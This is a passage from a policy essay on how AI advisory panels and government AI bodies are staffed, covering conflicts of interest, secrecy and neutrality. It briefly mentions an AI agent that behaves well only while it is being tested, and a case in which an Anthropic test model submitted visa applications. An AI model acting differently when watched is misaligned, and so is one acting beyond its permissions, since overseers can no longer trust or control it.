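Mixed groups often fail to use what their members know. In a common laboratory test, each member gets some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has, and the group can find the best option only by pooling them. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) reviewed 65 such studies. The groups spent far more of their discussion on shared facts than on unshared ones, and they were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. A lawyer on a panel could know of a decisive liability rule and never mention it. Dennis Stewart and Garold Stasser (1995)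 found that groups brought up more of the unshared facts when everyone knew in advance which member was the expert on what, which a chair could easily arrange.

Members may also defer to the wrong person. Mark Burgman and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, asked experts to predict how well they and their colleagues would answer factual questions in their fields. The experts largely agreed on who would do best, but their rankings were poor predictors of who actually did. On an AI panel, a Nobel laureate or the head of a famous laboratory could pull everyone toward a mistaken estimate. Deference raises ρ in the formula, so a panel chosen for its variety can lose the benefit of that variety during its first meeting.

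Similarly, Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) found that seeing other people's estimates made 144 students' answers more alike without making the group more accurate. Panels can reduce this effect by having members write down their estimates privately before they talk. Burgman and colleagues recommend broad groups with structured questions and feedback on how accurate members have been, which few political commissions provide.

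Jargon can make it harder for panel members to speak up. Hillary Shulman and colleagues (2020) had 650 adults read short passages about technologies such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. Those whose passages were full of technical terms felt less informed and less interested, even when given definitions. Panel members are more motivated than survey volunteers, but an ethicist who can't follow a talk on model training may well keep quiet.

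Mixed panels also take time, and more time doesn't guarantee agreement. The 2022 forecasting tournament lasted about four months and paid people for persuasive arguments as well as good forecasts. By the end, the typical AI expert still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, about eight times the typical superforecaster's 0.38 percent. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* that debate had hardly brought the two groups together. A commission that meets once a month for six months shouldn't expect to do better on that question.

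### Philosophers, lawyers and economists on real panels

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving is a good example of what disciplines outside engineering can add. The transport minister appointed 14 members, including philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and representatives of carmakers and consumers. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the group. Its 2017 report considered what a car should do if it can't avoid hitting someone. The commission ruled out any choice based on age, sex or physical condition, even though engineers could have programmed a car to spare the young before the old. It allowed programming that reduces the number of injuries overall.

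In 2021 Germany's parliament wrote the ban on weighing personal characteristics into its road traffic law. The ban came from a view about human dignity and could not have been derived from measurements of the car's performance. Germany's constitutional lawyers already shared that view with many philosophers, which is probably one reason the commission could agree on the ban.

Economists on these panels have mainly warned against predicting AI's effects on jobs from its abilities alone. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell led a study of AI and work that Congress requested from the US National Academies. Their committee's report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), explains that the effects also depend on whether employers use AI to replace workers' expertise or extend it, and on investments in training and new ways of organising work.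 It asked for better data on all of these. A panel made up only of computer scientists might have listed only the tasks that AI can do.

*Putting humans at the centre*, by Lennon and Mohamed, describes the UN's scientific panel on AI, whose members have technical expertise, experience in applied AI and safety, and backgrounds in policy, ethics and social impact. One member, the computer scientist Menna El-Assady, studies how people and AI systems change in response to each other, which affects whether a human reviewer can catch an AI agent's mistakes. A reviewer who has seen a thousand correct decisions may stop looking closely, so the share of mistakes caught in the first week could differ from the share caught in the tenth. Computer scientists would need help from psychologists to estimate that change.

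Someone also has to combine the members' knowledge into one analysis. In their Oxford plan for the UN panel, Morse and colleagues would reserve some seats for specialists and others for generalists. The generalists might draft the main report from the findings of all four working groups. Morse and colleagues also wanted the report to include every credible position. This would keep a minority discipline's views from being cut, although the drafters would still decide which positions were credible.

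### The EU's expert group and its red lines

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired it. A little under half came from companies and business associations, including Google, IBM, SAP, Bosch and Airbus. About a third worked at universities and research institutes. Most of the rest represented consumers, disabled people, trade unions or digital-rights groups, and a few worked for public bodies.

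The Commission wanted ethics guidelines first and policy recommendations afterwards. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, worked on the guidelines with Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning researcher at the retailer Zalando. They had to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Metzinger's list included autonomous weapons that kill, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control.

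The group published its guidelines on April 8, 2019, and Metzinger attacked them the same day in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. In *Ethics Washing Made in Europe*, he wrote that Ala-Pietilä had gently asked him to take out the word "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and others who wanted a more positive document then insisted on removing the term "red lines". The published text used "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger counted only four ethicists among the 52 members and concluded that industry was using ethical debate to delay binding law. He also complained that the group ignored long-term risks. The guidelines mentioned superintelligence only in a footnote, with the remark that many people thought it unrealistic.

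Metzinger still called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject, because the United States and China had nothing comparable. Luciano Floridi, another philosopher in the group, defended them in *Establishing the Rules for Building Trustworthy AI* (2019). Nathalie Smuha (2019), a lawyer who coordinated the group's work, explains that the guidelines and the policy recommendations were separate tasks. A proposed ban arguably belonged with the recommendations. When the group published those in June 2019, it did call for a ban on mass scoring of individuals, so industry members had not blocked every prohibition.

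The guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and transparency. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, names the group and lists its seven principles in the preamble. Several of these principles also correspond to binding duties for high-risk systems, while the red lines had more mixed results.

| Metzinger's red line | Guidelines (2019) | AI Act (2024) |
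|---|---|---|
| State scoring of citizens | A critical concern | Banned if it leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment; the ban also covers companies |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | A critical concern | Outside the law, which exempts military systems |
| AI that people can't understand or control | No prohibition; human oversight required | No prohibition; human oversight of high-risk systems, and risk management for the most capable general-purpose models |

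The group can't claim sole credit for the ban on scoring, since civil-society organisations and members of the European Parliament also pressed for prohibitions. But the episode suggests that a panel with many industry members can produce more than excuses for inaction. It also suggests that Metzinger missed part of the problem when he complained about the number of ethicists. The Commission's expert groups try to work by consensus, which lets a determined bloc soften a text however many ethicists are on the panel. Doubling the ethicists from four to eight would not have changed that, but a rule letting a minority publish its own red lines might have.

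### The President's Council of Advisors

The United States has gone much further in appointing people from industry. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) advises the White House on science policy. Presidents have had a similar committee since Franklin Roosevelt, according to a White House announcement quoted by Fortune (2026). President Trump named his first 13 members on March 25, 2026, and *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) lists their positions. *Trump appoints former Attorney General Bondi to White House AI panel* (Guldogan, 2026) reports one further appointment in May.

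| Background | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | 7 | Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sergey Brin (Google), Larry Ellison and Safra Catz (Oracle), Michael Dell (Dell), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD) |
| Nuclear and fusion energy companies | 2 | Jacob DeWitte, Bob Mumgaard |
| Other company founders | 2 | David Friedberg (farm technology), Fred Ehrsam (cryptocurrency and neurotechnology) |
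| Venture capital | 1 | Marc Andreessen |
| University research | 1 | John Martinis, a physicist |
| Law and government | 1 | Pam Bondi, a former attorney general |

The co-chairs are Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist. Sacks has since given up his other post as White House AI "czar", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

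Earlier councils had more academics. Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist* reports that President Biden's had 28 members besides its chairs, 19 of them academic researchers. Trump's first-term council had seven academics among 13 members, though Taylor counts eight among 15, perhaps because he includes everyone who served at any point. The kind of industry member has changed too. Taylor found that only two of the seven business members in Trump's first term were chief executives, while the other five ran research or technology for their companies. A head of research is more likely than a chief executive to know how a system works, and less likely to answer to shareholders for its sales.

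Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, complained that the list contained no biologist, which he thought left the country badly prepared for an age of biotechnology. His complaint became more pressing in October, when the administration's Super Intelligence Force decided to commission a report on AI risks from the council. According to NDTV, the report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Kratsios said the council would look at what new technologies mean for American workers, but Trump appointed no labour economist or trade unionist.

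Several members do have strong technical credentials. Su, DeWitte and Mumgaard have doctorates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Martinis shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics. Brin, Huang and Su belong to the National Academy of Engineering, according to the National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). Laura Greene, a physicist on Biden's council, called Martinis and Su outstanding. Zuckerberg and Nvidia said the council would strengthen America's position in AI (The Express Tribune, 2026).

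Kenny Evans, a science-policy specialist at Rice University, wasn't surprised by the choices. He told Nature that the council's membership has historically reflected the president's priorities, which in this case are AI, quantum technology and nuclear energy. Choosing members this way is reasonable when a president wants advice on carrying out his programme, but less suitable for a report on risks, where he needs people who might tell him that part of the programme is dangerous.

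Staff could fill some of the gaps in the members' expertise. Subcommittees do most of the council's work, and a federally funded research centre in Washington largely prepares its reports, so biologists could write the section on biosecurity. But the members would still decide what to endorse. Eight of the first 13 members lead, co-founded or invest in companies that develop AI or sell the chips, servers and data-centre capacity it runs on. If the council voted by simple majority, those eight could pass any recommendation on their own.

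They also don't represent the whole industry. Fortune noted that Trump's first list left out Elon Musk and Sam Altman, and it included nobody from Anthropic either. The council therefore had Zuckerberg and Huang but not Altman, Musk or Amodei, who disagreed with them in September about slowing down. Trump chose the members six months before that argument, so he can't have picked them for their side in it. Even so, readers could learn little about what developers in general believe from a report signed by Zuckerberg and Huang but not Amodei.

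### Disclosure, recusal, quotas and non-voting seats

The simplest remedy for a conflict of interest is disclosure. The European Commission's 2016 rules for expert groups distinguish members who serve as independent individuals from those who represent an organisation or a shared interest. Those serving independently must declare their interests, and the Commission publishes the declarations. Disclosure takes little effort and keeps knowledgeable people on the panel, but readers must work out how much to discount what a member says.

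People often don't discount advice enough when the adviser has a conflict of interest. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20, or about $24 if they had to disclose how they were paid. Disclosure may have made them feel free to exaggerate, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Unlike these advisers, an executive on a panel has a public reputation to protect. But requiring executives to disclose their positions would add nothing when those positions are already well known, as with Mark Zuckerberg's at Meta.

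Recusal means staying out of decisions that affect one's own interests. In the United States, many outside advisers serve as "special government employees", and it is generally a crime for them to take part in a particular matter that affects their own finances. The law allows waivers and exemptions, and it covers only matters that focus on specific parties or an identifiable group, so broad advice on AI policy could fall outside it. The law also doesn't cover advisers who openly represent a company or an industry, because they are not government employees.

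Recusal suits committees that decide cases one at a time, such as those that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new medicines. An expert with ties to one drug's maker can sit out that vote and return for the next. Even there, officials seldom require it. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined 221 meetings of these committees and found that at least one adviser disclosed a conflict at 73 percent of them, but only 1 percent of advisers were recused. Excluding the conflicted members' votes would often have narrowed the margin in a drug's favor, but it would not have changed any outcome.

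An AI panel doesn't decide cases one at a time, so a member's conflict of interest can extend to the panel's whole subject. If the President's Council had to recommend whether advanced models need a licence, recusal would remove at least eight of its first 13 members. That would leave at most the physicist, the two nuclear executives and the founders from farm technology and cryptocurrency, who together know much less about frontier AI. The convener has to deal with such conflicts when choosing members.

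A quota does that by limiting how many seats one interest can hold. The plan by Morse and colleagues, for instance, would allow people with industry ties at most three of the 15 to 20 seats in a working group. On a panel of 15, those three would need five allies to form a majority. General promises of balance are much weaker. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) said the council would include leading scientists and technologists from industry, academia and government. The executive order creating it also requires members to have "diverse perspectives and expertise", according to AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026). One of the 13 members is a professor, which was apparently enough to meet both commitments. Trump can add more members, since the council may have up to 24.

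Courts can occasionally enforce balance. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires many US advisory committees to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view they represent. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that a presidential commission on policing had broken this law because all its commissioners came from law enforcement. The Justice Department could release the report only with a disclaimer about the violation. But judges have disagreed about whether they can apply such a vague standard, so a founder who wants balance should state in the charter how many seats each group gets.

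Quotas require someone to classify the members, which can be difficult. Martinis counts as an academic, but he also co-founded a quantum-computing company. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) found that among computer scientists at four leading universities, more than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. A limit on company employees would not cover these researchers, but extending it to anyone who had ever taken company money might exclude most of the people who understand the systems.

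Ties to a single company may deserve the closest attention. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied 15 years of the drug committees' votes and found that advisers with financial ties only to the drug's maker favoured approval about 63 percent of the time, compared with about 52 percent for advisers overall. Advisers with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. This pattern may not carry over to AI regulation, because a licensing rule could cost all developers money and give them a common reason to oppose it.

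Non-voting seats let a panel hear from insiders without letting them help make the decision. The drug committees have a non-voting industry representative. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which judges whether substances cause cancer, has stricter limits. It may bring in "invited specialists" who have essential knowledge and a conflict of interest, but they can't chair meetings, write the text that interprets the cancer data or take part in the final evaluation.

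For an AI panel, that model looks better than filling the panel with executives or banning them. Developers' staff could explain how they test their models, answer questions and correct factual mistakes, then leave while the members draft. Morse and colleagues offer a milder version, in which separate councils for industry and civil society would comment on the draft report and could add footnotes that their own members unanimously approved. The unanimity rule would keep one company from filling the report with objections, though it might also prevent a small developer from recording its disagreement with the large ones.

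A developer without a vote can still mislead a panel by choosing what to show it. The panel would need its own experts who could spot a missing test. To keep them independent, the convener would probably have to pay them enough that they didn't need a consulting contract with the developer.

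## Military and intelligence members, and the cost of secrecy

Government agencies, like developers, can choose what to show a panel, and classification makes it harder for outsiders to notice what is missing. But soldiers and intelligence officers have experience that few academics or executives have. A panel can sometimes draw on that experience without secrecy, because a retired commander can give evidence in public. Secrecy is harder to avoid when the panel needs serving officials or the files they work from.

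### What practitioners know

Armed forces have already let machines take part in lethal decisions and have seen how this can fail. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. British investigators found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later reported that the Patriot system ran largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. An officer who knows this history will ask how much time human reviewers get to decide before the officer counts them as a safeguard.

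Military experience also helps people judge how an opponent will behave, which an engineer could be unable to do even while estimating a warning system's error rate. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, treated the report as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles.

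Intelligence officers are used to dealing with people who behave well only while someone is watching. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets. Agencies have since had to assume that passing a test may mean little. The same assumption is sensible for an AI agent that could recognise a test.

Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee what the Pentagon learned from Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an attempt to find threats in drone video. Analysts were watching footage for up to 16 hours a day. The software could spot objects, but that helped little while analysts had to switch between eight unconnected screens, so the project sent engineers to work alongside them.

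Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, also shows how operators can take a narrow view. He credits AI with helping American forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks during Operation Epic Fury in 2026, and with cutting targeting time from days to seconds, but he gives no figure for mistaken strikes. A panel would need someone to ask for one, because a reviewer who has only seconds to check each target is in much the same position as the Patriot crew.

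Security officials don't all think alike, however. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a survey about the risk that humans will lose control of AI. Nearly half of the respondents had served in the Defense Department or still did. A few dozen worried officials can't represent a department of about three million people, but they show that a convener could find military members who take the risk seriously.

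### Evidence that outsiders can't check

When a panel relies on classified evidence, the public sees only its conclusion. How far that conclusion should change a reader's mind depends on whether the panel might have reached it anyway. Let *p* be the reader's initial estimate that a danger is real, *h* the chance that the panel would warn of a real danger, and *f* the chance that it would give the same warning about a false one. After the warning, the reader should put the probability at

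*hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose *p* is 20 percent and *h* is 90 percent. A reader who thinks false alarms are rare, with *f* at 10 percent, should put the danger at 69 percent. A reader who suspects that the panel would sound the alarm in most cases, with *f* at 60 percent, should put it at only 27 percent. If the evidence were public, both readers could examine it and perhaps move closer to agreement. If it is secret, people who already trusted the government will believe the panel, and others mostly won't.

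A public summary can also mislead. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies produced a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons and released an unclassified version days later. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public version left out many of the caveats in the classified one, so it presented the agencies' judgments as more certain than they were. A panel that writes a public report and a classified annex could make the same mistake. Its founders could require both documents to give the same levels of confidence and record the same dissents.

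A government agency can stop sharing information without classifying it. The Commerce Department's AI testing center has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Congress began asking for an explanation in August. Outsiders could previously compare the center's reports on particular AI systems with the developers' claims, but they can no longer do this for newer systems.

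### Rivalry and the absence of foreigners

People whose job is to prepare for an enemy tend to describe a problem in terms of that enemy. This is useful when the enemy is the problem, but it can distort estimates. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, reassess secret evidence on Soviet forces. The organisers chose people who were already pessimistic about Soviet intentions. Anne Hessing Cahn's *Team B* (1993) recounts that the group expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, when it actually had 235.

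The pressure in AI is to move fast. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Basumallik and colleagues report. Imperfect alignment means that a system may pursue goals its makers didn't intend. Hegseth may be right for some uses, such as sorting supply orders. But a panel that starts by assuming he is right can't properly examine whether his claim holds for weapons, or whether a system that escapes American control would be as dangerous to the United States as a Chinese one.

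Security clearances also exclude most foreigners, because American rules normally limit clearances to US citizens. That shrinks the pool of experts. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, found that about 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China. Some have since become citizens, but others could not join a cleared panel. An all-American panel would also find it hard to persuade Chinese officials that a danger threatens both countries.

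The UN's scientific panel has members from many countries, but the General Assembly limited it to non-military AI. The Netherlands tried to fill part of the gap in 2023 by launching a Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, chaired by a former South Korean foreign minister. Its commissioners came from many countries, but they had no right to see any government's secrets.

### The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee

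Congress gave the question of military AI to the Pentagon's own leaders. Section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, names 13 officials to the AI Futures Steering Committee. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it together. The other members are the second-ranking officers of the five armed services and the National Guard, four under secretaries and the head of the AI office. Seven of the 13 are generals or admirals. The secretary may add people from elsewhere in the department and from "innovation centers", which might include a few academics.

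The committee has to write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist now, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The law also requires members to forecast how the technology will develop, study what adversaries might do with it and plan defences. They must consider how commanders would keep control of operations that rely on AI, and how a person could override a system.

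Senator Mike Rounds had proposed a similar committee in July 2025, in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025). House and Senate negotiators settled the final wording in December, as DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* describes. They kept the members, co-chairs and deadlines he had proposed but changed the committee's assignment.

| Subject | Rounds's bill | Final law |
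|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Meaning of AGI | Systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | No definition, though the text uses the term |
| First duty | Analyse the path toward AGI | Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI and reducing its risks |
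| Strategy | Adopt AGI, with ethical and policy guardrails | Adopt, govern and oversee advanced AI, with technical guardrails as well and attention to human override |
| Money | Consider purchase commitments, loans and public–private partnerships | Estimate the funding, staff and infrastructure needed |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

Rounds's version was mainly a plan for acquiring AGI, while the final law gives equal weight to controlling it. Because the final law drops the definition of AGI, the committee can start on today's agents without arguing over whether they count as AGI, but it could also decide that AGI is too far off to need much work.

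Senator Jim Banks tried to influence the agenda before the committee had to exist. In a letter of March 3, 2026, Banks (2026), in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, suggested six areas of work to Hegseth:

- How far China's best AI systems have come, and who builds them
- What Chinese scientists and officials believe about AI's future
- Whether AI that improves itself could give one country a lasting lead
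- How Chinese developers' security practices compare with American ones
- How China might sabotage American AI development
- How to detect AI systems that China has built or deployed in secret

All six questions concern rivalry with China, and none is about how the Pentagon would keep control of its own systems, though the law makes that part of the committee's job. Several of the questions matter for safety too. If AI could rapidly improve itself, for example, every government would need to know. But a committee short of time may answer the questions Senator Banks sent it before it studies how to keep control.

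Basumallik and colleagues calculate that the committee may meet only three or four times before its report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. The members run large organisations and may be tempted to send subordinates who can draft a report but can't settle a dispute between the Army and the Air Force.

Nobody outside the Pentagon can easily tell whether the committee has met. The law required the defense secretary to establish it by April 1, 2026, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public evidence by June 30 that he had. The law doesn't require him to announce it. Stanley, who has a seat on the committee by law, didn't mention it in his May 14 statement, but this proves little on its own because he was describing his own office's programmes.

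Banks asked for a staff briefing within 60 days, which Congress could turn into a regular requirement. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the law already requires briefings from another new Pentagon team that is developing tests for AI models. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires open meetings and public records, does not help here because it exempts groups made up entirely of full-time federal officials.

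The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the committee's report, so the public should learn something in early 2027. The committee then continues until December 31, 2027, with nothing further to deliver. Those 11 months could be its most useful, because members would have time to put the policy into practice and revise it, or members could stop paying attention once the report is in. An amendment filed in June 2026 with the House Rules Committee (2026) would instead make preparing for AGI a continuing duty of the Pentagon's AI office.

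### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force covers the whole government and gives intelligence an even more prominent place, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its chair. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

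None of the four is a career soldier or spy. Clayton is a lawyer who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, and he had been intelligence director for less than three months when Trump chose him. The Force therefore has the agencies' access to secrets but little of the operational experience that might justify it. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, notes that the job puts an intelligence chief in charge of broad discussions about domestic technology and the economy. Most of the evidence on those subjects is public.

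The Force held its first official meeting on October 15, 2026, and adopted its charter. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that this began a 120-day period for working out how government should handle AI. It ends around February 12, 2027, about two weeks after the Pentagon committee's report is due. The leaders divided up some of the work:

| Task | Who leads it |
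|---|---|
| Follow up the White House Accord with AI companies | Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director |
| Build a system for developers to report hacks, breaches and other problems | Michael |
| Report on AI's risks | The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology |

The Force also plans a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection. The Justice Department has set up its own task force, which is its main contact with Clayton's group. This task force has asked federal prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI investigation or bring charges. The National Law Review warns that this could slow investigations.

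The reporting system could be the Force's most useful product, since outsiders often learn of an incident only when a company chooses to disclose it. The four leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But no new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late. According to MeriTalk, Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody knew what authority Clayton would have, including whether he could review the most advanced models.

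The reports would go to government and not necessarily to the public. One of the main recipients is the Pentagon, which buys AI from the companies that would be reporting to Michael. It had a serious dispute with Anthropic over contract terms in February, and the Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Nothing suggests that the dispute affected the case, but a company might hesitate to report its failures to an official whose department decides whether to buy from it. Sending the reports to an agency that doesn't buy AI would reduce that worry.

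Michael also links the Force to the Pentagon's steering committee, on which his post gives him a seat. Stanley's office, now renamed the Super Intelligence Office, has reported to Michael since August 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. This overlap should help the two bodies avoid contradicting each other, but it also means one official is involved in the Pentagon's AI programmes, the policy for governing them and the national system for reporting failures.

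Trump promised that the Force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure companies and AI developers. The White House's account of the first meeting, which NDTV carried, adds civil liberties advocates and state law enforcement but omits religious groups. Neither list includes university scientists or foreign governments. The White House also didn't say whether it would publish what these groups tell the Force, or whether they would see a draft before it was final. Without one of those steps, outsiders can't tell whether their advice had any effect.

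### Bringing outsiders into secret work

The Pentagon has involved outsiders in better ways before. JASON is a group of several dozen scientists, mostly from universities, who have advised the US government since 1960. Most hold security clearances. They gather for several weeks each summer to work on problems that agencies bring them, and they choose their own new members.

That last rule protects JASON from a sponsor who wants friendlier advice. In 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which then funded the group, asked it to accept new members the agency had chosen. JASON refused and the agency withdrew its money, as Ann Finkbeiner recounts in *The Jasons* (2006). Another Pentagon office took over the funding. In 2019 the Pentagon's research office, which Michael now heads, let JASON's contract lapse, and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency stepped in to keep the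 group going. Choosing its own members made JASON's judgments independent, but the group still depended on a government agency to fund its work.

JASON's study of nuclear testing shows how outsiders with security clearances can contribute. In 1995 the United States was deciding whether to accept a complete ban on nuclear tests. Critics said that American weapons might become unreliable without testing, and judging that claim required secret design data. A JASON team led by the physicist Sidney Drell, with veterans of the weapons laboratories, concluded that the country could remain confident in its existing weapons without testing them. The group published its conclusions and kept the weapons data secret. President Clinton announced his support for a complete ban that August.

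Access to secrets was much less help with AI. In *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD* (2017), JASON said that AGI research was not advancing rapidly and advised the Pentagon to invest in it only modestly. It also said that most computer scientists thought claims of an existential threat from AI were uninformed. Eight years later, Congress ordered the Pentagon's top officials to prepare for AGI. The evidence JASON needed was mostly in published research, where security clearances gave no advantage. Its members may have shared the assumptions of the scientists they consulted, and a group that selects its own successors may also be slow to admit people who disagree with it.

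The Defense Innovation Board took a more public approach. The board is an advisory committee of technology executives, academics and former officials, and in 2018 the Pentagon asked it for principles on the ethical use of AI. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Over 15 months, the board consulted more than 100 experts, held public sessions at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and accepted comments from anyone. At a public meeting on October 31, 2019, it approved five principles, which called for military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

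Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted all five in February 2020, less than four months later. Because the board had published its version rather than sending him a secret memo, outsiders could see what he changed. The board wanted the Pentagon to be able to shut down systems that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". Esper's text mentions only "unintended behavior". The board also asked the department to avoid unintended bias that could harm people, while Esper promised to "minimize" bias and left out the reference to harm. Both changes are modest, but the first concerns escalation, which soldiers understand especially well.

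The principles are also general. They don't ban any weapon or set a level of reliability that a system must reach before a commander may use it. Because the board worked in public, its members may have found it easier to agree on general principles than on particular weapons, which they would have needed secret performance data to assess. A self-selecting, cleared group like JASON can therefore answer a narrow technical question and publish its conclusion, while an open board can work out principles and show how officials altered them.

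### Which questions need secrets

A forum in the US Capitol on September 18, 2025, gives some idea of how much people can accomplish without classified evidence. The Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, which also funded the event, brought together about 80 people from government, national security, universities, industry and civil society. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This gave officials some freedom to speak, and others could still criticize their arguments.

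The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (January 2026) summarises the discussion. Participants disagreed about when AGI might arrive but thought government should prepare anyway. They wanted officials to watch for specific abilities, such as automating AI research or working for long periods without supervision, because high scores on academic tests are a poor measure of strategic danger. They also favoured war games and emergency plans, which would be useful whichever forecast proved right.

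Panelists questioned the idea of a simple race with China. Using public information, they judged that competition among companies was driving AI development more than state strategy, and that China put more emphasis on spreading AI through existing industries. They distinguished two ways AI could lead to conflict. A country might attack or take some other drastic step to stop a rival from getting ahead, or it might use AI in a cyberattack or military decision that set off a war by accident. The two dangers call for different remedies, and a committee that thinks only about winning could make the first worse.

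The forum also discussed a central office, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, to combine intelligence, planning and policy on AI. The Super Intelligence Force resembles such an office in one respect, since Clayton's job includes "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*.

The forum's findings are limited because its main funder campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, and because the Chatham House Rule makes it impossible to tell whether the military participants agreed with everyone else. Still, without classified information, participants covered much of what Congress told the Pentagon's committee to study in the defence act it passed three months later. Classified evidence would have helped most on China, which several speakers wanted the security agencies to examine more closely.

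National security officials can overlook published research. Banks wrote that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised much of the national security community in 2025. But DeepSeek had published a detailed technical paper on one of its main models in December 2024, weeks before the model's low reported training cost caused alarm in Washington. Following published research earlier might have prevented some of the surprise.

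| Question | What public evidence can show | What classified evidence could add |
|---|---|---|
| How good are China's best AI models? | How released models perform in tests | What unreleased models can do |
| Has a country hidden an AI data centre? | Clues from satellite images, chip sales and power use | Intercepted messages and reports from informants |
| Could an AI model disable a power grid? | How it performs on simulated networks | The weak points of real grids |
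| When should an AI weapon need human approval? | Lessons from accidents, exercises and the laws of war | Error rates in recent operations |
| How much risk of catastrophe should a country accept? | The arguments and what voters think of them | Very little |

A panel that takes on several of these questions could give only the second and third to a small group with security clearances and keep the rest of its work open. The group would tell the other members its answer, how confident it is and whether anyone dissented, as JASON did in part with nuclear testing. For the power grid, it could publish how often a model succeeded but withhold the weak points the model used.

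The error rates of AI weapons are a harder case. A government may classify them to keep an enemy from learning a weapon's flaws, but the same figures could show that human approval isn't working. The Pentagon could publish overall rates after a delay or, if even that would help an enemy, give them to cleared members of Congress from both parties. Voters still couldn't check the figures themselves, but they could hear about them from people who don't work for the Pentagon.

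## Whether a government-appointed body can stay politically neutral

Showing secret figures to legislators from both parties helps only if each party keeps the other honest. Many plans for AI panels depend on the same assumption. Political neutrality, in the full sense, means that a body's membership, questions and findings don't depend on which party or state holds power. People who promise a neutral panel usually mean something narrower:

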